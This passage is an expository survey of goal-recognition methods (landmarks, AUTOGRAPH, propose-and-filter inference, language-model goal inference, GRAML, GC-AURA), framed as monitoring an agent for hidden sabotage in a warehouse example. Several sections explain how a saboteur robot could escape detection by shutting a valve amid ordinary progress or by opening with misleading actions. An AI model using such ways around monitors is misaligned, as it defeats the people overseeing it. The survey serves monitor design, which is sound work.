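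The algorithm labels a landmark definite or possible depending on whether the effect that led to it is known or uncertain. Suppose the agent must get through a locked door and scanning a badge is the only way to open it. Having the badge is a definite landmark if the model lists opening the door as a known effect of the scan, and a possible landmark if the model lists it only as a possible effect. Pereira acknowledges that a possible landmark may not be necessary.

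This search is fast but can miss landmarks, so the recognizer also checks each action it observes. It looks at the action's known preconditions and the facts the action is known to add or might add. If any of these facts is not among a goal's landmarks, the recognizer applies the same removal test to it and, if it passes, adds it to that goal's landmarks.

The simplest score for a goal is the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved, counting all three kinds equally:

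score(G) = landmarks of G achieved / all landmarks found for G.

A second version divides each landmark's weight by the number of candidate goals that share it, so distinctive landmarks count more. In one of Pereira's examples, one goal has the landmarks a, b, c and d, another has a, b and c, and the agent has achieved b, c and d. The simple scores are 3/4 (0.75) and 2/3 (0.67). In the weighted version, d counts as 1 and the shared landmarks count as 0.5 each, so the scores are 2/2.5 (0.80) and 1/1.5 (0.67). The gap grows because only the first goal requires d.

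### A badge that may be needed

Suppose the warehouse recognizer's candidate goals are again restocking the packing station and charging the battery. To restock, a robot has to open the storeroom, take the stock and deliver it. To charge, it has to drive to the charger and plug itself in. Opening the storeroom may also require a badge from the front desk, and the model marks this as a possible precondition. Fetching the badge has an action cost of 4 because the desk is far away, and every other action has a cost of 1.

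The table follows an honest robot that fetches the badge and then restocks the station. It leaves out facts that are true from the start.

| Latest action observed | Restocking score, ignoring the badge | Restocking score, counting the badge as a landmark | Charging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the badge | 0/3 | 1/4 | 0/2 |
| Open the storeroom | 1/3 | 2/4 | 0/2 |
| Take the stock | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0/2 |
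| Deliver the stock | 3/3 | 4/4 | 0/2 |

Pereira and Meneguzzi's method disregards possible preconditions when extracting landmarks, so it gives the scores calculated without the badge and identifies the goal one action later than it could. Pereira suggests that future work use possible preconditions as an additional source of landmarks.

A recognizer that compares costs could make a worse mistake if its model left out the badge altogether. Fetching the badge raises the cost of restocking from 3 to 7 and the cost of charging from 2 to 6, so it would score 3/7 for restocking and 2/6 for charging on Masters and Sardina's rationality measure. Even the higher score, 0.43, might be low enough to prompt closer surveillance. If the model correctly required the badge, the best restocking plan would cost 7 and the robot would score 1, the maximum.

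The landmark score avoids this false alarm because it does not penalize extra actions, but for the same reason sabotage can go undetected. Suppose the sprinkler valve is inside the storeroom. A saboteur that fetches the badge, opens the storeroom and shuts the valve scores 1/3 for restocking and zero for charging, so the recognizer reports that it is restocking. Shutting the valve changes neither score because, unlike a residual, the score measures only progress toward a goal. If the robot leaves with a top score of 1/3, the observer can tell that it did not complete a listed goal, but by then the valve is shut. If the saboteur also delivers the stock, it scores 3/3 for restocking, the same as a robot that only restocks.

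### Tests with up to 80 percent of the model uncertain

Pereira tested the method on thousands of problems from 15 domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages, preparing meals and breaking into computer servers. To make the models incomplete, he moved 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the known preconditions and effects to the lists of possible ones, and added some false possibilities. He gave the recognizer between 10 and 100 percent of the agent's actions. The baseline was an earlier landmark method that used only the known parts of the model. The table shows results for the simple score, averaged over all domains and all shares of observed actions.

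| Share of the model made uncertain | F1 of the baseline | F1 with all landmarks | F1 with only landmarks found from observed actions | Goals returned by the baseline | Goals returned with all landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 2.27 | 1.46 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 3.32 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 4.85 | 1.98 |

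The new method did much better than the baseline at every level, and most of the improvement seems to come from checking observed actions for overlooked landmarks. Using only those landmarks worked almost as well as using all three kinds. Leaving out possible landmarks lowered the F1 score by at most 0.01, but the uncertain effects still contribute indirectly because the check on observed actions also relies on them.

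Accuracy differs widely between domains, which the averages don't show. Pereira and Meneguzzi count an answer as correct if the true goal is among those returned. In the domain where a hacker attacks servers, accuracy with half the actions observed fell from 94 percent when 20 percent of the model was uncertain to 31 percent when 80 percent was. In a domain where an agent carries keys across a grid, accuracy with 30 percent of the actions observed rose from 45 to 99 percent over the same range. But when 80 percent of the model was uncertain, the recognizer returned an average of six of the roughly nine candidate goals. An uncertain model can make many goals look equally good, which leaves little chance of noticing that the true one is missing from the candidates.

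These tests also covered only gaps the modeler had marked. Every true precondition and effect was still in the model, at least as a possibility. The spill missing from the quadcopter's map was a different kind of error, because the map did not mark that spot as uncertain.

### When the observer cannot see what the agent is looking for

A model can also fail because it describes things only the agent knows. *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* (Rabkina, Kantharaju and colleagues, 2020) studied this in Minecraft. A simulated player gathers ingredients and makes one of up to seven foods, such as bread, cake or beef, and the recognizer has to infer which.

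They compared two recognizers. PANDA-REC uses planning software and a hand-built model that breaks each goal into smaller tasks and then into actions. It looks for a plan that begins with the observed actions and pursues a goal. AToM (Analogical Theory of Mind) has no such model. It stores examples of the player pursuing each goal, merges similar ones into general patterns, and compares new behavior with them.

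The researchers gave the recognizers progressively less information about the player's intentions. The plan provides the most, because it lists the actions the player intends to take. The player's own report of its actions provides less, but it still includes the target of each movement, such as a particular cow. An outside observer sees only that the player is walking toward some location.

| Information about the player | Accuracy of PANDA-REC | Accuracy of AToM |
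|---|---|---|
| The player's plan | 100% | 92% |
| The player's report of its actions | 63% | 90% |
| Outside observations, with a model or examples based on the reports | 30% | 90% |
| Outside observations, with a model or examples based on such observations | 63% | 88% |

Random guessing would be right about 14 to 17 percent of the time. PANDA-REC's accuracy dropped to 30 percent mainly because its model was too specific. To obtain chicken or beef, the player had to move toward a chicken or a cow, but an outside observer could not see which animal, if any, the player was approaching. PANDA-REC therefore failed to recognize these goals, even though both were on its list. Removing the unobservable details from the model restored its accuracy to 63 percent.

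If an observer treated every such failure as a sign of an unlisted goal, a player that only wanted a chicken would cause a false alarm. AToM was more robust in these tests, but it needed about 90 labeled examples in most of them. It also returns the goal of the most similar stored case, so it would probably mislabel a saboteur's new goal as one of the stored goals. The tests were small, with 100 records of each kind, and used complete tasks, so they do not measure how early AToM could recognize a goal.

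PANDA-REC can reject a listed goal because of a single action. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a cook who picks up and chops an onion, then picks up a plate before continuing with the soup. If the model of soup-making doesn't include picking up a plate, this type of recognizer rules out soup despite the other evidence for it. The paper's alternative gives each goal a probability and allows for actions unrelated to it, so one odd step makes soup less likely without excluding it. This would reduce false alarms, but the same tolerance would help a saboteur whose task takes only one odd step, such as shutting a valve.

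### Different plans for the same goal

A listed goal can also be hard to recognize when the agent's plan is unlike those in the recognizer's tests. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the standard test problems all come from planning programs that search in similar ways, and do not include different sequences of actions for the same goal. They used a planner that can list many plans to generate five for each goal, then tested a leading landmark recognizer on all of them.

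One of their examples has four candidate arrangements of lettered blocks. The agent's goal was to put D on R, R on A, and A on W. After the researchers randomly removed half of the actions from each of five plans for this goal, the recognizer identified the goal from only one of the five.

To measure reliability, they calculated how often the goals returned by the recognizer were correct, but gave credit for a goal only if the recognizer identified it from enough of the five plans. The results depend heavily on how many were required:

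| Share of actions observed | Precision if one plan in five is enough | Precision if three are required | Precision if all five are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that the standard tests hide a bias toward certain planners. But the five versions of each problem differ both in the plan and in which actions the researchers removed. When the recognizer saw every action, so that only the plans differed, requiring success on all five versions lowered precision by only two points. The low figures may therefore be due more to missing actions than to unfamiliar plans.

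In other tests, too, this method's accuracy depended heavily on how much of the plan was observed. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested it in four domains with complete models. It was 45 percent accurate with a tenth of the actions observed, 69 percent with half, and 99 percent with all of them. They also gave language models the same domain models and lists of goals. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, improved from 47 percent with a tenth of the actions to 79 percent with all of them, while the older GPT-4o stayed at about 44 percent.

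### Explaining a residual before raising an alarm

Since a modeling error or an unfamiliar plan can leave a residual, an observer could check whether any plausible correction to the model removes it. In the warehouse, adding a badge requirement to the model makes the trip to the front desk fully rational for a robot that wants to restock. An alarm that sounded only when no correction explained the behavior would not sound for this trip, but it would also miss a saboteur that needed the badge to reach the valve.

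The observer can often avoid this tradeoff by checking the uncertain item. For example, someone can try the storeroom door without a badge. This does not depend on the robot's cooperation, as asking it why it went to the front desk would. If the door opens, the robot's trip to the front desk still needs an explanation.

But correcting the model cannot add a missing goal to the list. Pereira and Meneguzzi's definition of the problem, like the standard one, requires the true goal to be among the candidates, and Abdelwahed and colleagues' program for generating test problems adds the true goal to each list. High accuracy in these tests therefore shows that a recognizer can find the right goal on the list, but doesn't show whether it would detect that the goal was missing. Researchers could test this with the same data by deleting the true goal from each list and measuring how often the highest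 remaining score was low enough to trigger an alarm.

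## Generating candidate goals from the actions seen so far

Instead of working from a fixed list, a recognizer can generate candidate goals as it observes the agent, using the actions so far as clues to what the agent might want. It can then recognize a goal that nobody listed, provided that it generates that goal in time.

### Any combination of facts as a possible goal

*Domain Independent Goal Recognition* (Pattison and Long, 2010) describes AUTOGRAPH, a recognizer that needs only a domain model and a record of the agent's actions. Any combination of facts can be a hypothesis. In the example with lettered blocks, where the listed goals were RED, BED and SAD, AUTOGRAPH's hypotheses would also include BRED and every other arrangement of the blocks.

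The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, so 30 facts give about a billion. AUTOGRAPH therefore stores one probability for each fact and treats the probability of a combination as the product of its facts' probabilities. This assumes that the parts of a goal are independent, which is plausible for packages going to different addresses but less so for a tower, where the right place for one block depends on the others.

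The initial probabilities depend on each fact's role in the domain model. A fact gets a high probability if some action can achieve it but no action requires or undoes it, because an agent would have little reason to achieve it except as a goal. A package being inside a truck gets a low probability because the package is probably being moved somewhere else. Facts that never change get zero. The effects of actions available at the start get a probability near zero, because a goal one step away would require almost no planning. Pattison and Long call their exact values somewhat arbitrary, though the choice made little difference in early tests.

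After each action, AUTOGRAPH estimates how many steps away each fact is. It raises the probability of facts that have come closer and sets the probability of those that have moved away to zero. It leaves the other probabilities unchanged, since the agent may already have achieved those facts. Landmarks are an exception. When one comes closer, the facts it leads to also become slightly more probable. To name a goal, AUTOGRAPH sorts the facts into groups that exclude one another, such as the possible locations of one package. It then picks the most probable fact from each group if its probability exceeds a threshold.

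Pattison and Long tested AUTOGRAPH on problems from five planning domains. Each pair of numbers in the table gives precision, the share of reported facts that belonged to the true goal, followed by recall, the share of the true goal's facts that AUTOGRAPH reported.

| Domain | 25% of the plan seen | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 62% / 22% | 81% / 42% | 93% / 66% | 96% / 100% |
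| Drivers and trucks | 43% / 12% | 56% / 29% | 72% / 50% | 94% / 73% |
| Air travel | 30% / 10% | 42% / 26% | 61% / 48% | 81% / 70% |
| Depots | 15% / 7% | 20% / 21% | 34% / 50% | 52% / 93% |
| Storage | 17% / 14% | 29% / 49% | 27% / 64% | 30% / 91% |
| Average | 33% / 13% | 46% / 33% | 57% / 56% | 70% / 85% |

Halfway through a plan, AUTOGRAPH had found only a third of the goal on average. In the depots domain, precision was still low at the end of the plan, partly because a truck stops wherever it makes its last delivery, and AUTOGRAPH counted that location as part of the goal. Pattison and Long also tried ignoring the observed actions and combining the initial probabilities with the final state. This raised precision in four of the five domains, by more than 40 percent in two, so for a finished plan, knowing which facts were natural goals was often more useful than knowing which actions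 the agent had taken.

AUTOGRAPH could catch a saboteur that the landmark method misses. The warehouse robot that delivers its stock and also shuts the sprinkler valve gets a perfect landmark score for restocking, but AUTOGRAPH can report both the delivery and the shut valve as the robot's goal. The shut valve starts with a high probability, although nobody listed it, if nothing in the domain model requires the valve to be shut or reopens it. But its initial probability is negligible if the robot starts beside the valve and can shut it in one action. AUTOGRAPH cannot generate the hypothesis at all if the domain model leaves out the valve.

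Pattison and Long point out, however, that each state the agent reaches could be exactly the one it wanted, in which case its actions so far would fit perfectly. So if every combination is allowed and the agent has not wandered about, some goal will always explain its behavior and the residual will be close to zero. An alarm can then no longer depend on the lack of an explanation, and the observer has to judge how likely or how harmful that goal is.

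### Unlisted combinations of listed goals

A more modest approach keeps the list but allows its goals to combine. People often combine goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured, which combines the goals of running it and avoiding injury. Ten listed goals allow 45 pairs and 120 triples, and a designer would be unlikely to write them all down. *A Model-Based approach for Recognizing Unknown Goal Combinations* (Yankovich and Kaminka, 2026) addresses the problem of recognizing these unlisted combinations. Kaminka's research proposal treats it as an open problem.

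Recognizing combinations of goals would remove one cause of false alarms. The honest warehouse robot, for example, looked more suspicious than the saboteur because it alternated between restocking and charging. If a planner searched for the most efficient way to do both, charging on the way would require little extra effort, and most of the residual would disappear.

A combination of goals can be harmful even if each goal is harmless on its own. Cleaning staff may have good reason to unlock a back door on some days and to cover a camera on others, but someone who does both on the same night may be letting in a thief. A recognizer that treats every combination of ordinary goals as ordinary would miss this.

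### Proposing goals and filtering them

AUTOGRAPH scores facts individually and does not check how well a complete goal explains the whole record. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that makes this check, but only for a few goals at a time. The method is meant to explain how people can guess a stranger's purpose within moments, even though the possible purposes are endless.

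One test uses a game called Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks and an observer guesses the word it is spelling. The observer gets no list of candidates, and the word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. Depending on the set of blocks, there are between 145 and 807 possible words.

The algorithm keeps a small set of N candidate words, each with a weight. After every action, it first proposes N new words by completing a partial word that the agent could build from the blocks as they stand. It uses statistics about which letters occur together in English words, so proposing a word is almost instantaneous. Usually it completes the tower that the agent has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the algorithm considers whether the agent moved the last block to reach one beneath it, and tries to complete a word with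 one of the blocks that were underneath.

It then weights each new word:

weight = P(word) · P(actions so far | word) / Q(word).

P(word) is the prior, which is higher for more common words. The second factor is the likelihood, which comes from simulating a noisily rational agent that wants to spell the word, with β set to 1. Q(word) is the probability that the algorithm would propose the word. Dividing by Q(word) corrects for the algorithm proposing some words more often than others. If it proposes one word ten times as often as another, each appearance of the first word counts a tenth as much.

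For words already in the collection, the algorithm multiplies the weight by the probability of the latest action. Finally, it resamples by drawing N words from the whole collection, with probability proportional to their weights, and merges any duplicates. Words that fit the actions poorly tend to drop out. The algorithm repeats this cycle with the next action.

In one example, the agent puts the block I on top of N, so that the tower reads INK, and the algorithm proposes "pink". Then the agent puts T on top of P. An agent spelling "pink" would have moved P onto the tower, and would now have to take T off first. The simulated plan for "pink" therefore gives this action a low probability. "Pink" loses most of its weight, and resampling removes it.

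We can estimate how much weight "pink" loses. Suppose T and P both started on the table, and picking up a block and putting it down each cost 1. Picking up T adds 2 to the cost of spelling "pink", because the agent must put it down again. Placing it on P adds another 2, because the agent must lift it off and put it elsewhere. With β at 1, if the goal is "pink", each of these moves is exp(−2), or 0.14, times as probable as the best one. The weight of a word for which both moves are ideal would therefore rise by a factor of about 55 relative to "pink". A method that only completed words would keep proposing "pink", because INK is still standing.

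### Comparing the method with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method with the guesses of 100 people, who each watched eight of 16 scenarios. The animation paused at set points so that participants could add or remove guesses. A correct word earned a bonus of ten cents divided by the number of guesses listed, which discouraged participants from listing every possible word. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 responses because the participants never updated their guesses or only added to them.

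The study then measured how much each method's distribution of guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two alternatives were exact inference, which scores every possible word after each action, and proposing words without weighting them by plans.

| Method | Overlap with human guesses | Average probability given to the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing and filtering, 2 to 50 candidates | 0.33 to 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.95 |
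| Exact inference over all the words | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.14 to 0.15 | less than 0.01 |

These differences in overlap are small. Even two halves of the human group overlapped by only 0.44, and the researchers had tuned their parameters to match the human guesses. The clearest evidence that people reason about plans comes from scenarios where an obvious guess stops making sense, as with "pink". In another, the agent puts M on F, which makes "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". In these scenarios, both people and the combined method did considerably better than proposals alone.

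For someone building a monitor, the speed is more impressive than the overlap. With two candidates, the method ran about 90 times as fast as exact inference and was at least as accurate. Exact inference did no better probably because its prior came from word frequencies, which were only a rough guide to the words the researchers had chosen. But with two candidates, the results also varied widely between runs. The probability given to the true word averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so two identical monitors could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. With 50 candidates, the standard deviation fell to 0.05.

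### Misleading starts and uncommon words

Some scenarios began misleadingly, with actions that seemed to spell one word but were preparation for another. In one, people and the two-candidate version of the algorithm both put high weight on "atom" and "custom" after eight steps. Exact inference is less vulnerable to this because it keeps a score for the true word from the beginning. With more candidates, the algorithm mostly avoided this mistake because it proposed new words at every step, but people tended to hold on to their first ideas.

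A saboteur could deliberately mislead a recognizer by starting with actions that point to several ordinary goals. If the recognizer keeps only a few candidate goals, the ordinary ones may take up all the space. It can still recover if it later proposes the true goal again, because it scores each new proposal against all the actions seen so far. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that a variant could forget old observations to save time. That variant would be less able to recover.

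In the last condition, the true word was long or uncommon ("aft", "chump", "wizard" or "banish"). The researchers designed the scenario for "chump" so that "jump" and "hump" would seem likely. Most people did not think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step, and the algorithm with two candidates did not generate it until then either. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability by the tenth step despite its low prior, so there was already evidence for "chump", but the other observers were not considering it.

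A two-step delay matters less in a word game than when an agent is walking toward a sprinkler valve and will shut it on the twelfth step.

### Goals that the proposer never suggests

If the proposer never suggests the true goal, the algorithm behaves like a recognizer with an incomplete list and can become almost certain of a wrong goal. The residual would show the poor fit, but only if someone calculated it separately.

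The chance that the proposer generates the goal at least once depends on Q, the probability that it does so on any one attempt. The table shows this chance over 12 steps, assuming Q stays the same.

| Probability per proposal | 2 proposals per step | 50 proposals per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 6% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% |

A proposer that learns from ordinary behavior will tend to give sabotage a very low Q. It learns which subgoals go together, for example that robots which open the storeroom usually take stock to the packing station. If only one storeroom visit in 10,000 has ended at the sprinkler valve, an accurate proposer will suggest the valve about that often. If none has, it may never suggest the valve. *Generation of Suspicious Behavior* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes suspicious behavior as a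 departure from what is normal in a setting, with an unknown motive that suggests risk. Records of normal behavior are a poor source of hypotheses about such motives. Masters and colleagues study how to generate suspicious behavior artificially, which could supply a proposer with examples, but only of kinds of sabotage that someone knows how to simulate.

Dividing by Q offers another solution. Because this step corrects for how often each goal is proposed, a designer can make the proposer suggest harmful goals far more often than they occur without making the recognizer assign them a higher probability. Suppose that one proposal in ten is drawn at random from a list of 20 outcomes that would hurt the team. Each outcome then has a 1 in 200 chance of coming up in any given proposal and, with 50 proposals per step, a 95 percent chance of coming up within 12 steps. Most of these goals will fit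 an honest robot's actions badly and will soon drop out. The designer still has to imagine the outcomes, but a rough list of things worth protecting is easier to write than a list of everything a saboteur might want.

Recognition is much faster when the right goal is among the candidates. Suppose the warehouse recognizer assigns the sprinkler goal a prior 10,000 times lower than that of restocking. Each of the saboteur's actions has probability 0.2 under restocking, and the best action for reaching the valve has probability 0.7 under the sprinkler goal. If the saboteur always takes the best action, each step multiplies the odds in favor of the sprinkler goal by 3.5, and it overtakes restocking after eight steps. The catch-all hypothesis needs 18 steps, even with its much higher prior of 0.01. If the proposer adds the sprinkler goal only at step 15, the algorithm scores it against all 15 actions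 at once, and the goal immediately leads restocking by about 14,000 to 1.

A proposer can also work from the structure of the task instead of records of behavior, so it needs no examples of sabotage. AUTOGRAPH does this by favoring facts that serve no further purpose. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) look for bottleneck states in a task and treat them as possible subgoals that a user left unstated. Their system then asks the user about these subgoals in as few questions as possible.

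### Language models that rank goals and those that invent them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting statistics about subgoals from large language models, whose training text covers far more human goals than any warehouse log. However, researchers who use language models for goal recognition often have them choose from a supplied list of goals instead.

Gusmão and colleagues gave models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, a prompt that listed every candidate goal, including the true one, and instructed them to score each goal so that the scores added up to one. This left no way to answer that none of the goals fit. In one case, a small model, Qwen 3.5, chose a goal not on the list, and the researchers counted this as a failure.

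Within these limits, the best model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which identified the true goal 97 percent of the time after seeing all the actions. After seeing a tenth of them, it identified the true goal 67 percent of the time, but it named an average of five goals as equally likely. All the models did worse on goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o often gave reasons that contradicted its own scores. A monitor that relied on such explanations to decide whether a goal fit could easily be misled.

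In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used a language model to generate the hypotheses. In their task, a person looking for lunch can choose among three restaurants but cannot see from the starting point whether the Japanese one is open. The person walks toward it until it is in view, then turns around and eats at the Chinese restaurant. GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes and estimated how probable each action would be under each hypothesis. The method then combined these estimates using Bayes' rule.

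If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the best explanation was that the person liked Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave this hypothesis a posterior of 48.4 percent, while GPT-4o gave it only 1.2 percent when judging the same 20 hypotheses directly. The language model could generate the right hypothesis and still rate it as unlikely, which is a good reason to weigh the hypotheses in a separate calculation.

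If the restaurant was open, turning around made no sense for someone with a strong preference for any one kind of food. The method then gave 41.8 percent of the probability to three vaguer hypotheses, including that the person chose at random. The random-choice hypothesis works rather like a catch-all, and GPT-4o generated it unprompted. But GPT-4o generated the list before it was given the person's actions, so a person who had gone there to check whether the staff had left would probably also count as choosing at random.

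Other systems revise the list as they go. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, a system that infers goals from conversation. For example, a user who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for 12 and then rule out dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version, the model also compares the sets in pairs and scores each by its share of wins. If it rates two sets as equally unlikely, both take a loss, so the scores, unlike posteriors, can all be low at once. This could indicate that the right goal is missing. Ma and colleagues use low scores as a reason to keep talking to the user, but they don't claim that the method converges on the truth.

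In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe BALI, a system for robots that help in a kitchen. BALI uses a language model to suggest meals that fit the person's actions and stated wishes, such as "something sweet and healthy", and adds and drops meals as the cooking continues. The researchers ran 967 simulations in which the person was making one of 30 dishes, and tested versions of the system with and without a list of the dishes.

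| Version | Top guess correct | True dish among top three guesses | Unneeded steps by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list, a simpler method that uses only actions | 50% | 87% | 11.8 |
| No list, BALI | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| No list, BALI with questions | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |
| List of 30 dishes, BALI | 63% | 89% | 1.9 |
| List of 30 dishes, BALI with questions | 64% | 90% | 1.6 |

Averaged over all the steps of a run, BALI had the true dish among its top three guesses more often without a list of dishes than with one, though the robot also took more unneeded steps. Generating goals can evidently work well when the goals are familiar. All 30 dishes were kinds of pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie or parfait, which appear many times in any language model's training data. The simulated cooks also made no mistakes, and none was trying to spoil the meal.

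Much of BALI's advantage comes from the person's cooperation. A saboteur would not describe its goal truthfully, so the first row may be a better guide to how a system like BALI would perform against a saboteur. BALI also uses how evenly its probabilities are spread over the candidate dishes to determine when to ask a question, so it does not ask if one wrong dish has nearly all the probability.

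An observer can ask a language model directly for harmful goals, which is one advantage it has over a proposer that has learned only from warehouse records. If the observer tells the model that a robot has fetched a badge and opened the storeroom, the model could list theft, arson and tampering with the sprinklers alongside restocking. A separate calculation would then have to weigh each suggestion against the robot's actions, giving harmful goals a low enough prior that the observer does not mistake an unusual but harmless errand for arson.

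## Learning to recognize new goals after deployment

A recognizer that does not propose goals itself can still learn new ones if someone supplies them. For example, if a warehouse opens a second packing station, its operators will want the recognizer to consider that destination right away. Older learning-based recognizers could take hours to prepare for a few new goals, while several recent ones take seconds or minutes. Their designers had announced goals in mind, like the packing station. A saboteur hides its goal, so faster learning helps against sabotage only sometimes.

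### Why training one policy per goal is slow

Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-written domain model with learning by trial and error. For each listed goal, their program practices in a simulation, where it receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. It gradually learns a Q-function, which estimates the future reward from taking each action in each state. Dividing these values by their sum gives a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each state:

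π(a | s, G) = Q(s, a, G) / Σ Q(s, a′, G).

To recognize a goal, the program compares the observed actions with the policy for every goal and returns the goal whose policy is closest.

The comparison is fast, but each new goal requires training another policy from scratch. In tests by Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (*ODGR*, 2024), training took an average of 485 seconds per goal on a small grid. Training time is also hard to predict. Elhadad and Mirsky (*General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, 2025) trained a policy for the same maze goal twice, changing only the random seed. One run succeeded within about 300,000 steps, and the other had not succeeded after 2 million.

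### Goals that arrive over time

Shamir and colleagues define a problem called online dynamic goal recognition, in which the recognizer receives its inputs in stages. It first receives the possible states and actions, then a set of goals, and then one or more sequences of actions to explain. Later a new set of goals replaces the old one, and more sequences follow. For each sequence, the recognizer must return the goal from the current set that best explains it. In their example, an observer watching a conference visitor on a day off might first want to know which town the visitor is heading for, then which attraction in that town, and then which exhibition in a museum.

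This definition divides the recognizer's work into three periods. Domain learning happens before any goals arrive, goal adaptation happens between the arrival of the goals and the first observation, and inference happens once there are actions to explain. Recognizers that use planning software do most of their work during inference. Amado and colleagues' method moves that work to goal adaptation, which is a problem if the goals keep changing. The newer methods do as much work as possible during domain learning, when it doesn't delay an answer.

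Shamir and colleagues showed that a simple program can recognize new goals after deployment. It trains policies for three base goals on a grid, then builds a policy for a new goal by averaging the Q-values of the base policies. At each square, it gives more weight to base goals that lie in the same direction as the new one. Building a policy this way took 1.56 seconds instead of 485. On an empty grid, the average F-score was 0.95, compared with 0.98 for policies trained from scratch. The researchers expect averaging to fail where Q-values change abruptly from one state to the next.

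### Learning a distance between action sequences

*GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) presents a system that learns to detect whether two sequences of actions lead to the same goal. The system then compares new behavior with examples instead of building a policy for each new goal.

During domain learning, simulated agents pursue a set of base goals, and the system collects pairs of their action sequences. It labels a pair 1 if both sequences lead to the same goal and 0 if they don't. Two identical copies of a neural network each read one sequence and turn it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The similarity of embeddings v and w is

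similarity = exp(−Σ |v[i] − w[i]|),

where the sum adds up the differences between corresponding numbers. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. If the differences add up to 0.2, the similarity is 0.82, and if they add up to 3, it is 0.05. Training adjusts the network so that the similarity comes close to the label. The system also deletes random parts of the sequences, so that the network learns to handle incomplete observations.

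The system can adapt to a new goal without further training of this network if it has at least one example of an agent pursuing that goal. An expert or a planner can supply the example. One version of GRAML generates its own examples with a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input and so can pursue many goals. To recognize a goal, the system cuts the examples to the length of the observed sequence, embeds the examples and the sequence, and returns the goal whose examples are most similar to the sequence on average.

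Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML in two grids, two mazes, a parking lot and a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a point. Each test introduced three to nine new goals. The table compares GRAML's accuracy with that of policy-based methods. These were Amado and colleagues' method in the grids and versions of DRACO, a neural-network method, in the other environments.

| Environment | First 30% of actions: GRAML / comparison | First 70%: GRAML / comparison | All actions: GRAML / comparison |
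|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | 35% / 40% | 55% / 58% | 82% / 90% |
| Mazes | 51% / 50% | 83% / 82% | 80% / 84% |
| Parking lot | 43% / 42% | 76% / 54% | 89% / 71% |
| Robot arm | 45% / 35% | 82% / 79% | 92% / 95% |

GRAML was about as accurate as the alternatives and adapted to new goals much faster. In the parking lot, it took 36 seconds to prepare for a new set of goals, while training a separate DRACO policy for each of five goals took ten hours. With the robot arm, GRAML took 87 seconds. In the mazes, it needed no computing time to adapt because experts supplied the examples, not counting the experts' time.

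GRAML's large accuracy advantage in the parking lot is only over the version of DRACO that uses one policy for all goals. In *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) also tested the slower version, which trains a policy for each goal. It was 95 to 100 percent accurate there, compared with 54 to 85 percent for the version of GRAML in the table. Training separate policies can still be the better choice when there is time.

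### Policies that take a goal as input

Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use a goal-conditioned policy for recognition. In their system, GC-AURA, a simulated robot arm practices reaching random points, and the policy receives each point's coordinates as input. Adapting to a new goal can then require only entering new coordinates. If the goal is very different from those in training, the system can train the policy a little further. It can also reuse a policy stored from an earlier task.

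To recognize a goal, GC-AURA goes through the observed actions and asks what the policy would have done in the same states if it had been pursuing each candidate. The distance for a goal is

distance = average of |observed action − action chosen by the policy for that goal|,

and the system returns the goal with the smallest distance.

Training this policy took about 1,400 iterations, compared with 400 for a DRACO policy that could reach only one point. With four or more goals, the shared policy therefore takes fewer iterations than separate DRACO policies. The researchers tested recognition on 20 problems, with four possible goals, a tenth of the actions visible and varying amounts of noise. GC-AURA had a perfect F-score after 600 training iterations, while DRACO did not reach one with 400 iterations per goal.

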